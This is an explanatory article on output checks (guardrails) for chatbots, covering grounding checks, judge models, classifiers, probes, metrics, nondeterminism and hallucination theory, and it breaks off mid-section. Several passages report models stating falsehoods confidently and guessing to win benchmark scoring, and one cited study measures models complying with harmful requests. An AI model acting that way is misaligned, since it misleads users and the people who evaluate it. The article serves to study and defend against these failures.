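# Checking generative AI answers before they are sent: factual accuracy, suitability for the user and fit with the audience

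## What is an output check, and what does it look for?

An output check is a test that a chatbot, shopping assistant, government help service or other generative AI product runs on an answer after the model writes it and before the user sees it. The product then sends the answer or holds it back, depending on the result. Companies in the field usually call this check an output guardrail. It can be as simple as a search for banned words or as elaborate as a second language model that grades the answer.

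OpenAI's *Developing Hallucination Guardrails* (2024), a tutorial for programmers, gave an early definition of a guardrail as a set of rules and checks meant to keep a model's outputs "accurate, appropriate, and aligned with user expectations". An answer can easily have one of these qualities without the others. For example, a true answer may be unsuitable for a child, and one that is both true and harmless may still make an upset customer more upset.

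### A refund question, from message to reply

One example in the tutorial is a return policy for a fictional shop. A customer who simply dislikes an item gets a full refund within 30 days of ordering, half the price between 31 and 60 days, and nothing after that. Suppose a customer tells the shop's support assistant that they ordered a shirt 45 days ago, don't like it, and want their money back.

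Many assistants first screen the user's message. One example is GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot for questions about its published guidance. *GOV.UK Chat*, an official record published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in October 2025, says the system searches every incoming question for text shaped like an email address, phone number or card number, and rejects the question if it finds any. The shirt question contains no such text, so it goes through.

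Next the assistant searches the shop's documents for passages close in meaning to the question, finds the return policy, and adds it to the text the model will use to answer. Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. GOV.UK Chat does this across roughly 100,000 web pages, which its developers have split into about 700,000 pieces.

The model then writes the draft one token at a time, where a token is a whole word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one and adds it to the text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example "So long and thanks for", where the next word is "all" with probability 0.44 and "the" with probability 0.33. Once the model has picked "all", the probability that "the" follows is 0.77. Because the model draws from these probabilities, the same refund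 question can produce different drafts, so one good answer does not guarantee that the next will be good.

That procedure does not check whether a sentence is true. Models therefore hallucinate, meaning they present false or unsupported statements as fact. A model working alone is an especially poor source on one shop's refunds. As Jurafsky and Martin point out, its training text presumably never included a company's internal documents, and its knowledge stops at the date of training. Without the shop's refund policy, it will tend to give a refund period typical of shops in general. Including the policy in its input makes the right figures far more likely, but still not certain.

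Suppose the draft offers a full refund on any item within 90 days. The output check compares this with the policy, finds no support for the 90 days, and stops the draft. The customer gets a fallback, perhaps a prewritten apology or a transfer to a member of staff. If the draft had offered half the price, the check would have passed it and the assistant would have sent it.

The check needs the retrieved policy as much as the model does. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) measured this dependence in a system that makes four decisions in order: whether to admit a request, how to handle it, whether the retrieved evidence is good enough to use, and whether to release the finished answer. On 200 test questions, the release decision was correct 96.0% of the time when the check had the retrieved passages and 69.5% without them. Without the passages, the check blocked 34.0% of answers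 instead of 5.5%, while the answers it released were about as faithful as before. Withholding the passages therefore seems to have done harm mainly by causing the check to block sound answers.

### Truth, suitability and audience fit

The 90-day draft fails on truth. It may be courteous and suitable for any reader, but the refund period does not exist.

Products often test for truth by checking a narrower property, whether an answer is grounded, meaning that the documents supplied to the model support it. If the shop abolished half refunds last week but its search index still holds last month's page, a draft that offers a half refund is grounded but false. *When Context Misleads* (2026) treats this as a trade-off between faithfulness to the retrieved text and factual accuracy, and proposes a method for deciding which source the model should rely on for each request. Retrieval can also fetch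 the wrong passage. *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (Geissler, Carella and colleagues, 2026) starts from the concern that irrelevant text will mislead the model. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists groundedness (the answer follows the retrieved content) and factual accuracy (the facts hold up against GOV.UK sources) as separate testing criteria.

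A true sentence can also fail a check against the source. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the manual for a checking service from Amazon's cloud business, describes a strict setting that lowers an answer's score for anything the source does not state, including reasonable inferences. The service scores relevance separately because an answer can be true and grounded but useless to the user. For example, if the source gives the capitals of the UK and Japan and the user asks for Japan's, the reply that London is the capital of the UK does not answer the question.

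Suitability is how well the answer fits the person who will read it. Suppose the customer has mentioned being 13, and the draft correctly offers half the price, then adds that the money will arrive today if the customer opens a store credit account by sending a full name, home address and date of birth. If the shop really runs such a scheme, every statement in the draft is true, and the answer would be fine for an adult. But it invites a child to take out credit and hand over personal details. Comparing the draft with the return policy will not reveal this problem, because it depends on who the reader is, so a suitability check needs some information about the user.

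Audience fit is about how the answer will come across. Another customer writes that her shirt was for her father's funeral and arrived a day late, 45 days ago, and that she would like her money back. The draft reads: "Order is 45 days old. Refund is 50%." This is correct and suitable for a reader of any age, but she will probably find it cold. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) describes a similar failure in test conversations about takeaway orders. A model correctly followed a policy of giving no refund without evidence, but the paper faults it for "empathy exhaustion". A draft could also fail in the opposite way, by offering her sincere condolences and a full refund. She would welcome it, but the refund offer would be false, since the policy allows her half. This may be the worse failure, because she has every reason to rely on the offer.

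A product need not test for all of this, so an answer can pass an output check without being tested for accuracy. DSIT describes the live check in GOV.UK Chat as a second pass by a language model that looks for unwanted advice and for problems of language, tone and quality. *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, the developers' notes, gives personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric as examples of what the check should exclude. The official record lists other measures against inaccurate answers, namely testing, links to the source pages and a reminder to users to check what they read.

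### How output checks differ from other safeguards

NVIDIA's guardrail software manual, *Guardrail Types*, lists five places where a developer can put a control: the user's input, the retrieved documents, the course of the conversation, calls to outside tools, and the output. Input and output controls are the most common. An input filter examines only the question, so it can't catch a false answer to a harmless question about a shirt.

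An instruction to the model is not an output check, because it does not examine the draft answer. In *What Makes a Sale?* (2026), a simulation of online retail, the prompt forbids the customer-service model to state any return period that is not in the written policy. That probably makes invented return periods rarer, but a draft could still contain one. According to its decision record, *Output guardrails* (2024), the GOV.UK Chat team added an output check because deliberate attempts to provoke bad answers had exposed problems that the team did not believe it could fix by rewording the prompt.

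Training happens even earlier and affects every answer by changing what a model tends to write. Zhou and colleagues consider it valuable but no substitute for controls while the product is running. Tests before release estimate how often a system goes wrong on a sample of questions. The Government Digital Service uses both automatic scoring and expert reading for these tests. Once the chatbot is live, the Service also monitors conversations and flags possible problems for staff. Such monitoring can improve the answer the next customer gets, but it is too late for the customer who has already read the 90-day promise. Of these measures, only the output check can stop a particular bad draft from reaching the person who asked.

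### Rules, classifiers, judges and people

Four kinds of checker do most of this work.

- A fixed rule looks for an exact pattern, such as any number of days other than 30 or 60 in a sentence about refunds.
- A classifier is a model that assigns a text to a category, usually with a score, for instance 0.92 for "rude".
- A judge model is a language model with a prompt that tells it how to assess another model's answer.
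- A human reviewer reads the draft and approves, rewrites or rejects it.

AWS's *GENSEC02-BP01 Implement guardrails to mitigate harmful or incorrect model responses* rates human review as the most trustworthy but slowest of these methods, and advises companies to keep it for the most critical answers.

The judge in GOV.UK Chat receives the draft answer and a numbered set of rules, and returns either an all-clear or the numbers of the rules that the draft broke. The judge in the OpenAI tutorial scores each sentence 0 or 1 for factual accuracy, relevance, compliance with policy and coherence with the conversation. A sentence passes only if it scores 1 on all four.

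The tutorial also shows, apparently by accident, how a judge can go wrong. Its prompt includes an example assessment for the judge to imitate, in which a draft promises a full refund because the customer ordered the shirt within the last 30 days. The sentence gets full marks, with the policy's 30-day rule cited as evidence. But the customer never gave an order date, so nothing supports the claim that this order falls within the 30 days.

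### Measuring how often a check is right

A check can fail by letting a faulty answer through, which is a miss, or by stopping a sound one, which is a false alarm. Suppose the shop's assistant writes 100 answers, staff later establish that 10 were faulty, and the check had sorted them like this:

| | Faulty answers | Sound answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check stopped the answer | 8 | 4 (false alarms) | 12 |
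| Check let the answer through | 2 (misses) | 86 | 88 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Precision is the share of stopped answers that really were faulty, here 8 out of 12, or 0.67. Recall is the share of faulty answers that the check stopped, 8 out of 10, or 0.80. F1 combines them as their harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the lower of the two figures:

$$F_1 = 2 \cdot \frac{0.67 \cdot 0.80}{0.67 + 0.80} \approx 0.73$$

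The share of answers sorted correctly would be a poor guide to how well the check works, because a check that never stopped anything would have sorted 90 of the 100 answers correctly, compared with 94 for this one.

All of these figures depend on the threshold, the score below which the check stops an answer. Many checks score how well the source supports the draft on a scale from 0 to 1. In an example from the AWS manual, the service blocks anything that scores below 0.7. Suppose the shop raises its threshold from 0.7 to 0.8, and the check now stops 9 of the faulty answers along with 11 sound ones. Recall rises to 0.90, precision drops to 0.45 and F1 falls to 0.60. The shop might still prefer the new setting if a false promise does it much more harm than an unnecessary apology, a difference that F1 does not take into account. In *Output guardrails*, the GOV.UK Chat team gave particular attention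 to false alarms, because they would make the chatbot less useful, and accepted the risk of misses while the trial was closed to the general public.

Published scores also depend on which answers the tester counts as the target. OpenAI reported a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 1.00 for its guardrail on model-generated test conversations, and concluded that the guardrail could accurately identify hallucinations. But OpenAI counted the accurate answers as the target, the reverse of the definitions above. The recall of 1.00 therefore means that the check raised no false alarms, and the precision of 0.97 means that about 3% of the answers it passed were inaccurate. Neither number gives the share of inaccurate answers that it caught. A check that passed every answer in a set of 97 accurate and 3 inaccurate ones would get the same two scores.

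## Why do probabilistic models need these checks more than deterministic programs do?

A deterministic program always returns the same output for the same input. For example, if a shop's policy is to refund half the price of a 45-day-old order, ordinary code for that policy would calculate the same refund every time it ran. A language model is probabilistic, so it can give different answers to the same question.

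In the conference talk *Trust, but Verify*, Rajpal (2023) used this difference to argue for output checks. Rajpal co-founded Guardrails AI, which makes software for such checks. The talk compares a model with a database, which always gives the figure that matches its stored records when asked how much a customer spent last month, so other programs can rely on it. A program that relies on a model has no such assurance, and if it acts on a wrong answer, it carries the error forward. Rajpal called nondeterminism the root cause of AI applications that work for their developer but fail for the next person who tries them.

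Random draws produce wrong answers and make testing harder, but a model without any randomness would still need most of the same checks.

### How temperature changes the odds of a wrong answer

Before a model draws a token, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. For a token $i$ with score $z_i$, the probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

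where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks something other than its most probable token. A low temperature stretches the gaps between the scores and a high one shrinks them.

Suppose the shop's assistant has written "You can get a full refund within" and can continue with either "30 days", which is correct and scores 2, or "90 days", which is wrong and scores 0. For simplicity, each phrase counts as one token. At temperature 1, $e^2$ is about 7.39 and $e^0$ is 1, so the wrong answer has a probability of 1/8.39, or 12%. At temperature 0.5, the scores become 4 and 0, and the wrong answer appears only about 2% of the time. At temperature 0, the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random.

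Small risks add up in a long answer because it contains many choices. If ten of those choices each carry an independent 2% risk, the chance that at least one goes wrong is about 18%.

### Different answers at temperature 0

A model usually isn't deterministic in practice, even when it always takes the top-scoring token. The AI company Thinking Machines tested this for *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family, at temperature 0, and got 80 different completions. The most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Both are true, so this difference was harmless, but in the same way an answer could say 30 days in one run and 90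 days in another.

The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracts $10^{20}$, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts $10^{20}$ from itself first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

A server that runs a language model handles many people's requests together in a batch, and the fastest way to split up the additions depends on the size of the batch. The server may therefore add the numbers for the refund question in a different order on a busy afternoon than at night, which changes the scores slightly. If two tokens are nearly tied, this can make the other one score higher, and the model then continues from a different text. Customers can't control who else is asking questions, so for them the answer varies, even though an engineer could fairly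 call the server deterministic because an identical batch would give identical results.

Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant routines so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this batch-invariant code, all 1,000 completions were identical. The code is slower, though. In a separate trial with a smaller model, 1,000 short texts took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after some tuning.

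In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on four kinds of chip, 50 times per configuration, and examined the token probabilities. Rounding substantially changed only probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9, and the softmax formula explains why. If rounding shifts the gap between two tied scores by 0.1, one token's probability moves from 50% to 52.5%. If the scores are 8 apart, the same shift moves the weaker token's probability only from 0.034% to 0.037%. Server load therefore mostly changes answers in which more than one next token was reasonably likely.

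### What testing before release can prove

A change of wording matters only if it changes what the answer tells the user. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured one change that clearly matters, between refusing a request and complying with it. Larsen gave four models 876 requests for harmful or prohibited material, and ran each request five times at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen then calculated how often a single run agreed with the majority of the five runs at the same temperature:

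| Temperature | Agreement of a single test with the majority of five |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% |
| 1.0 | 90.3% |

An engineer who tests each request once at temperature 1.0 would therefore mislabel the model's usual behaviour on about one request in ten. The risk of drawing the wrong conclusion from one test rose with temperature, but the models did not become clearly worse. Full compliance was rarest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0%, perhaps because some of the output was too incoherent to help anyone. The models had only 7 to 12 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more consistent.

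Running more tests helps, but slowly. Suppose the shop runs 1,000 independent test conversations and finds no faulty answers. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^{1000}$. The highest failure rate that the shop can't rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.003$$

So a perfect score is compatible with a failure rate of about 0.3%, or 3,000 bad answers in a million conversations. A model that fails once in a thousand answers would pass the whole test 37% of the time. The shop would need about three million clean trials to lower that limit to one in a million. An output check partly addresses this problem because it examines every live answer, including the ones no tester thought of. If its recall is 0.80, it stops about 2,400 of those 3,000 bad answers.

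Even the 0.3% figure holds only if the test questions resemble what customers ask, the testers spot every fault, and the model stays the same afterwards. The last condition often fails for companies that rent a model from a provider. Rajpal described prompts that had worked well but became less effective when the provider changed the underlying model.

Engineers can read a conventional program's code to choose their tests, so they don't have to rely on random inputs, for which the same arithmetic would apply. The coded version of the refund policy has three branches. An engineer can read them, test orders that are 30, 31, 60 and 61 days old, and be confident about every other order, because the code handles day 45 exactly as it handles day 31. Nobody can read a language model in this way. A correct answer about day 31 is some evidence that the model will be right about day 45, but not proof.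 At a temperature above 0, the model may even get the same question about day 31 wrong the next time it is asked.

### Would a model without randomness still need checks?

Suppose the shop pays for batch-invariant code and sets the temperature to 0. Every customer who sends the same message now gets the same reply. Whether the reply is right depends on which phrase had the higher score:

| Temperature | Wrong answers if "30 days" scores 2 and "90 days" scores 0 | Wrong answers if the scores are the other way round |
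|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27% | 73% |
| 1 | 12% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 98% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% |

When the model's most likely answer is wrong, lowering the temperature makes it give that answer more often. At temperature 1, a few customers would have been told the right refund period by chance.

A model can give a wrong answer however its random sampling turns out. In a small test reported in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The right answer is 1, but the model answered 2 or 3 every time, so the variation between its answers wasn't the problem. DeepSeek-R1, which is from the same company but writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly.

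Conventional programs go wrong too. A bug can overcharge every customer for months, and careful programmers add output checks, such as a rule that no refund may exceed the purchase price. But an engineer can usually trace a bug to particular lines, change them, rerun the case that failed and expect it to stay fixed. A language model has no line containing the 90 days that an engineer could change.

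People tend to use "nondeterminism" to mean three different things: sampling, the open range of inputs and outputs, and the lack of an exact specification.

Sampling is the easiest of these to remove. Once a shop removes it, staff can reproduce an answer that a customer complains about, but only if they have the customer's exact message.

The range of inputs and outputs is a harder problem. A web form for refunds might accept only an order date, whereas a chat box accepts any text. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens could in principle write more than $10^{93}$ different 20-token replies. Small changes in the input can matter even when the randomness is low. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, ran prompts repeatedly at temperature 0 and divided the number of distinct answers by the number of runs. For OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, the result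 was 0.24 when the prompt stayed the same and 0.57 when Nicholson swapped in synonyms or rephrased it slightly. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 0.09 to 0.27. This small study covered only two models and counted every change of wording as a new answer, even a harmless paraphrase. Still, customers seldom phrase a question identically, so a stable answer to one exact message is only limited evidence that other customers asking the same question will get the same answer.

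Lastly, an exact specification is often missing. The refund policy can be a precise rule, but nobody has written one for "suitable for a 13-year-old" or "kind to someone who has just lost her father". Without such a rule, a programmer has nothing to code and a tester has no agreed right answer. Even the harm done by a factual error is hard to state exactly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. Researchers have also proved that no check can exactly enforce certain policies, even when they are stated precisely.

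The open range and the loose specification seem to matter more than the sampling. The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues describes a system that never hallucinates because it looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, passes well-formed sums to a calculator, and answers "I don't know" to everything else. This system would hardly need an output check for truth, but it would be useless to a customer who wants to explain about the funeral.

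### Why models state falsehoods at all

None of this explains why a model would ever give "90 days" the higher score. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) offers a statistical explanation that covers only arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday.

Their argument starts with the Good–Turing estimate, an old method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 1,000 facts are drawn at random from some source and 200 of them turn up exactly once, the next fact has an estimated 20% chance of being new. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match real frequencies, just as it rains on about 30% of the days for which a good forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. A calibrated model trained on those 1,000 facts has to spread roughly 20% of its probability over statements it never saw in training.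 False statements vastly outnumber true ones among these, and the model can't distinguish them, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods.

In the simplest version of the result, for $n$ training documents and with at least 99% probability,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

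where $\widehat{MF}$ is the number of facts that appear exactly once in training, divided by $n$. The bound holds even if the training data contain no errors at all.

The bound is useful only when false statements vastly outnumber true ones, as they do for lunches. Each birthday has only 364 wrong dates, so the third term would be 300/364, or 0.82, which makes the bound useless. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues proved a sharper version that also covers prompts and answers of "I don't know". Its corresponding term for birthdays is only 2/364. Under this version, if 20% of the birthdays in 100 million training examples appear exactly once, a perfectly calibrated model should get at least about 18% of birthdays wrong.

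They reached this through a more general result that a model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice the rate at which its own probabilities misclassify statements as valid or invalid. This suggests that judging an answer is easier than writing one, but the classifier in the proof is the model itself, so the result doesn't show how well a separate judge would check the output.

The bound doesn't cover every kind of error. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to make errors about facts that appear many times in its training data, such as the titles of well-known books, or about systematic facts such as sums. Errors that contradict a document supplied to the model aren't inevitable either, because a system can compare the answer with the document and filter them out. The shop's 90-day refund period is an error of this kind, so a customer need not see it if the shop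 has a check good enough to catch it.

The bound also describes models straight after their initial training on text, but products use models that developers have trained further, partly to reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues explain why hallucination persists by pointing to the tests developers use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's guess at a date has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so the model scores higher on average by always guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined worked this way, and the tenth gave only partial credit for "I don't know".

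One proposal is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and not answering scores 0, a model with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p - 3(1-p)$ from answering, which is positive only when $p$ is above 75%. A model with a 60% chance of being right should therefore not answer.

The 2026 paper in *Nature* adds examples from current systems. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers nearly every question and gets more than three quarters wrong. It still scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer. Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple safeguard on four leading models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, withholding an answer when two attempts disagreed. Every model gave fewer wrong answers but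 also fewer right ones, so anyone ranking the systems by accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. A shop that judged its output check only by the number of correct answers sent would make the same mistake.

This account of the incentive is convincing, but it does not measure how much of the hallucination in today's products comes from that incentive. Developers can also reward "I don't know" in training, regardless of what the public rankings reward. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument and extends it to training on human ratings. Raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hesitant one, so a model can get a higher reward for inventing a plausible answer than for saying "I don't know".

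Two later publications seem to disagree on whether hallucination is inevitable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that it is not, because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain. It also argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that any model that produces statements outside its training data will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data alone doesn't change this.

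The conflict comes mostly from the proof's assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for strangers' birthdays, but wrong for a refund period printed in the model's input and for sums, where a calculator can give a correct answer that nobody has written before. Das and Srivastava interpret hallucination as the result of a model producing new statements without feedback on their meaning, and suggest that evaluating the outputs and adjusting the model could reduce it. An output check does this kind of evaluation one answer at a time, without changing the model.

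### Are the checks themselves deterministic?

A deterministic check would be an attractive remedy if the main problem with models were that their outputs vary. The consultancy McKinsey states in a guide to AI guardrails that "most guardrails are fully deterministic", but it gives no count and also lists language models among the techniques for building them.

Fixed rules give the same result every time they check the same answer. Classifiers generally do too, because they compute a score and compare it with a threshold without drawing anything at random, though rounding could tip a score that lies very close to the threshold. It is doubtful that language models used as judges are this consistent. Rajpal reported running the same evaluation five times with a language model as judge at temperature 0 and getting different results each time, but did not name the model or say how large the differences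 were.

In some of Larsen's tests, a model gave the same response, character for character, in all five runs at temperature 0, so any disagreement between the labels had to come from the judge. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave inconsistent labels on 9 of 154 such requests for one model and 1 of 643 for another. It was running at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably contributed. This matters in practice because GOV.UK Chat relies on a judge of this general type.

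Repeatability is useful in a check because engineers can test a fixed rule like any other code and show a customer or a regulator exactly why it stopped an answer. But repeatability doesn't make the rule's verdicts correct. For example, a rule might stop any sentence about refunds that contains a number of days other than 30 or 60. It will always pass the false sentence "You can get a full refund within 60 days" and stop the true sentence "Your order is 45 days old, so you can get half your money back". It will also pass "ninety days" if the model spells the number out.

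A classifier can have the same defect in a less visible form. If its training examples contained few polite falsehoods, it may give a polite but incorrect promise of 90 days the same favorable score every time, so repeated runs would not reveal the error. To find it, someone has to compare the classifier's scores with answers they have fact-checked separately.

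## How is an answer checked against a source or a rule?

Most systems check an answer against a document by splitting the answer into single factual statements, called claims, and looking for support for each one in the document. *CREDENCE* (2026) begins its history of the approach with FActScore, a 2023 method that grades a long text fact by fact. If the source is a rule, such as a refund policy, a program can also compare the numbers directly or try to prove that the answer follows from the rule.

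### Checking a three-claim answer

Suppose the customer with the 45-day-old shirt gets this draft: "You ordered the shirt 45 days ago, so you can get half your money back. It will reach your card within five working days." The check first has a language model rewrite the draft as a list:

1. The customer ordered the shirt 45 days ago.
2. The customer can get half the price of the shirt back.
3. The refund will reach the customer's card within five working days.

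The third claim says "the refund" where the draft said "it", because each claim has to make sense on its own.

Next, the check looks for the passage that bears on each claim. Software converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding, and measures how similar two lists are, with 1 for the same direction and about 0 for unrelated texts. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) scores a claim $c$ with

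$$R(c) = \max_{d \in D}\,[\,\mathrm{sim}(x,d)\cdot \mathrm{sim}(c,d)\,]_+$$

where $x$ is the user's question, $D$ is the set of retrieved passages, and the plus sign means that negative values count as 0. A passage therefore has to be close to both the question and the claim. If the refund rule scores 0.8 against the question and 0.9 against the second claim, the product is 0.72. A page about delivery with scores of 0.4 and 0.3 gets 0.12, so the check pairs the claim with the refund rule.

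The same paper uses this score to filter answers, dropping any claim that falls below a calibrated threshold. This takes little computation, but a claim can score well because it is on the same topic as the passage, even if the passage doesn't support it. For example, "a full refund within 90 days" is probably almost as close to the shop's rule as "a full refund within 30 days". A stricter check therefore adds a step to determine whether the passage supports the claim.

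The customer's own message supports the first claim, so a check against the policy alone would reject it. The second claim needs both sources, because the message gives the 45 days and the policy grants half the price between 31 and 60 days. Neither source mentions five working days, so the third claim is unsupported, even if the shop's bank is usually that quick.

Claims like the second one cause many false alarms. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a research assistant that searches in several stages, used a judge model to count supported claims. The judge found support for 29.0% of the claims written by the model Qwen3.6 with one-step retrieval, and for 62.7% with the full system. The claims it still rejected typically combined several passages, so the remaining 37% is not a hallucination rate. In earlier runs, the log left out the passages from some search stages, and the difference between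 the two systems did not appear until the researchers logged the passages from every stage.

Many checks also record why a claim failed. A promise of 90 days contradicts the policy, which researchers call an intrinsic hallucination. The policy neither supports nor contradicts the claim of five working days, so that claim is an extrinsic hallucination. Both normally count as failures.

Finally, the check combines the results. It could report the share of supported claims, here two out of three, or it could fail the whole answer because one claim failed. The strict rule suits the shop, because one wrong claim can mislead a customer who needs the money by Friday, even if the rest of the message is right. But the strict rule is more likely to fail long answers. Bokkasam and D (2026) report in *Spyre-Accelerated Retrieval-Augmented Generation on IBM LinuxONE* that their check flags roughly 12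 to 15% of the claims made by a model with 8 billion parameters. If each claim had an independent 13% chance of being flagged, about a third of three-claim answers would contain a flagged claim, and so would 98% of thirty-claim answers.

### Does splitting help?

Splitting an answer into claims seems to help only if each claim gets its own evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) tested this on collections of claims for fact-checking. On the PHEMEPlus collection, splitting raised F1 by 0.06 when every part came with matching evidence. When every part came with the same evidence, splitting made almost no difference on PHEMEPlus and lowered F1 by 0.07 on another collection, MMM-Fact. So a shop that splits its answers and compares every claim with the same long page may gain nothing.

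The split can also go wrong. If the list above had said only "customers can get half the price back", it would have left out the condition about 31 to 60 days, and a careful judge would be right to reject the claim even though the draft was sound. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) trained a small model to split text in a way that suits the checking model. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on supported and unsupported texts, was 71.4% over six tests, compared with 50% for guessing. On chatbot answers that averaged more than 30 claims each, one of the checking models rejected too many.

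### Four ways to score support

An entailment classifier is a fairly small model trained to judge whether a text entails a statement, meaning that anyone who accepts the text must also accept the statement. MiniCheck, a widely used example, takes a document and a claim and returns a score.

A judge model gets the same material, and a developer can adapt the judge to a new policy by editing its prompt. In Google's benchmark FACTS Grounding, several judge models first disqualify answers that don't address the request, then check whether everything in each remaining answer comes from the supplied document. The benchmark averages their verdicts (Google DeepMind, 2024).

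A token-level detector labels each token of the answer as supported or not. It would mark only the words "within five working days" in the draft, so the shop can see exactly what to fix. LettuceDetect, one such detector, has at most 396 million parameters. It relies mostly on surface features of the text and can miss a fluent paraphrase of something that isn't in the source.

The newest method reads a model's internal numbers instead of its verdict. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, published in October, give the documents, the question and the finished answer to a second model, the observer, which writes nothing. As any language model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. The method takes these lists from a layer near the middle, keeps only the ones for the answer's tokens, averages them, and compresses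 the average to 512 numbers, $\mathbf{x}$. A simple formula, called a probe, turns these into a probability:

$$P(\text{unsupported}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b)}}$$

Here $\mathbf{w}$ is a list of 512 weights and $b$ is a constant. The researchers fitted both to 15,090 answers that people had labelled. The probe does not use the hidden states of the documents because faithful and unfaithful answers can draw on the same passage.

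Earlier probes read the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer. *LatentAudit* (Yu, Xing and Han, 2026), for example, measures how far those states lie from a representation of the evidence. A company that rents a model over the internet usually can't see that model's hidden states. But it can run its own observer and use it to check answers from any model.

Rathmayr and colleagues compared all four methods on RAGTruth, a benchmark of nearly 18,000 answers that six models wrote from supplied documents. People marked the unsupported words in these answers. The test portion has 2,700 answers, of which 34.9% contain at least one unsupported passage. The main measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen faulty answer gets a worse score than a randomly chosen sound one. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect check would get 1.

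| Method | AUROC | F1 at the default threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment classifier (MiniCheck) | 0.663 | 0.577 |
| Judge model (Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters) | 0.661 | 0.239 |
| Token-level detector (LettuceDetect, large) | 0.864 | 0.792 |
| Observer probe (Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters) | 0.894 | 0.763 |
| Average of detector and probe | 0.924 | 0.820 |

The comparison favours the lower rows. The detector and the probe were trained on RAGTruth's training answers, whereas MiniCheck and the judge were not. MiniCheck also seems to have received whole answers instead of single claims. The judge was a very small model by current standards, used one untuned prompt, and almost never labelled anything unsupported.

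The researchers also compared the probe with a judge built on the same model. They asked each of four observer models directly whether the answer contained anything unsupported, and AUROC was at least 0.166 lower than with the probe on that model. The hidden states apparently carry information about grounding that is missing from the model's yes-or-no reply, although a better prompt would probably recover some of it.

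All the methods are harder to use when errors are rare. On answers by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, about a tenth of which were faulty, the probe's F1 at the default threshold dropped to about 0.40. When nearly all answers are sound, a check that wrongly stops a small share of them will raise many more false alarms than true ones. A company whose model rarely makes errors therefore has to choose the threshold using its own model's answers.

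### TRIVIA+ and the trouble with staged errors

Amazon and Carnegie Mellon University released a benchmark in May 2026 to test how well such checks handle errors that nobody had inserted deliberately. For *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) took questions and their accompanying documents from five existing collections, including web searches and medical texts. They put the questions to a large commercial model and kept those where its answer shared few words with the reference answer, because such answers were more likely to contain errors. Two smaller models, Gemma 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, then answered the same questions.

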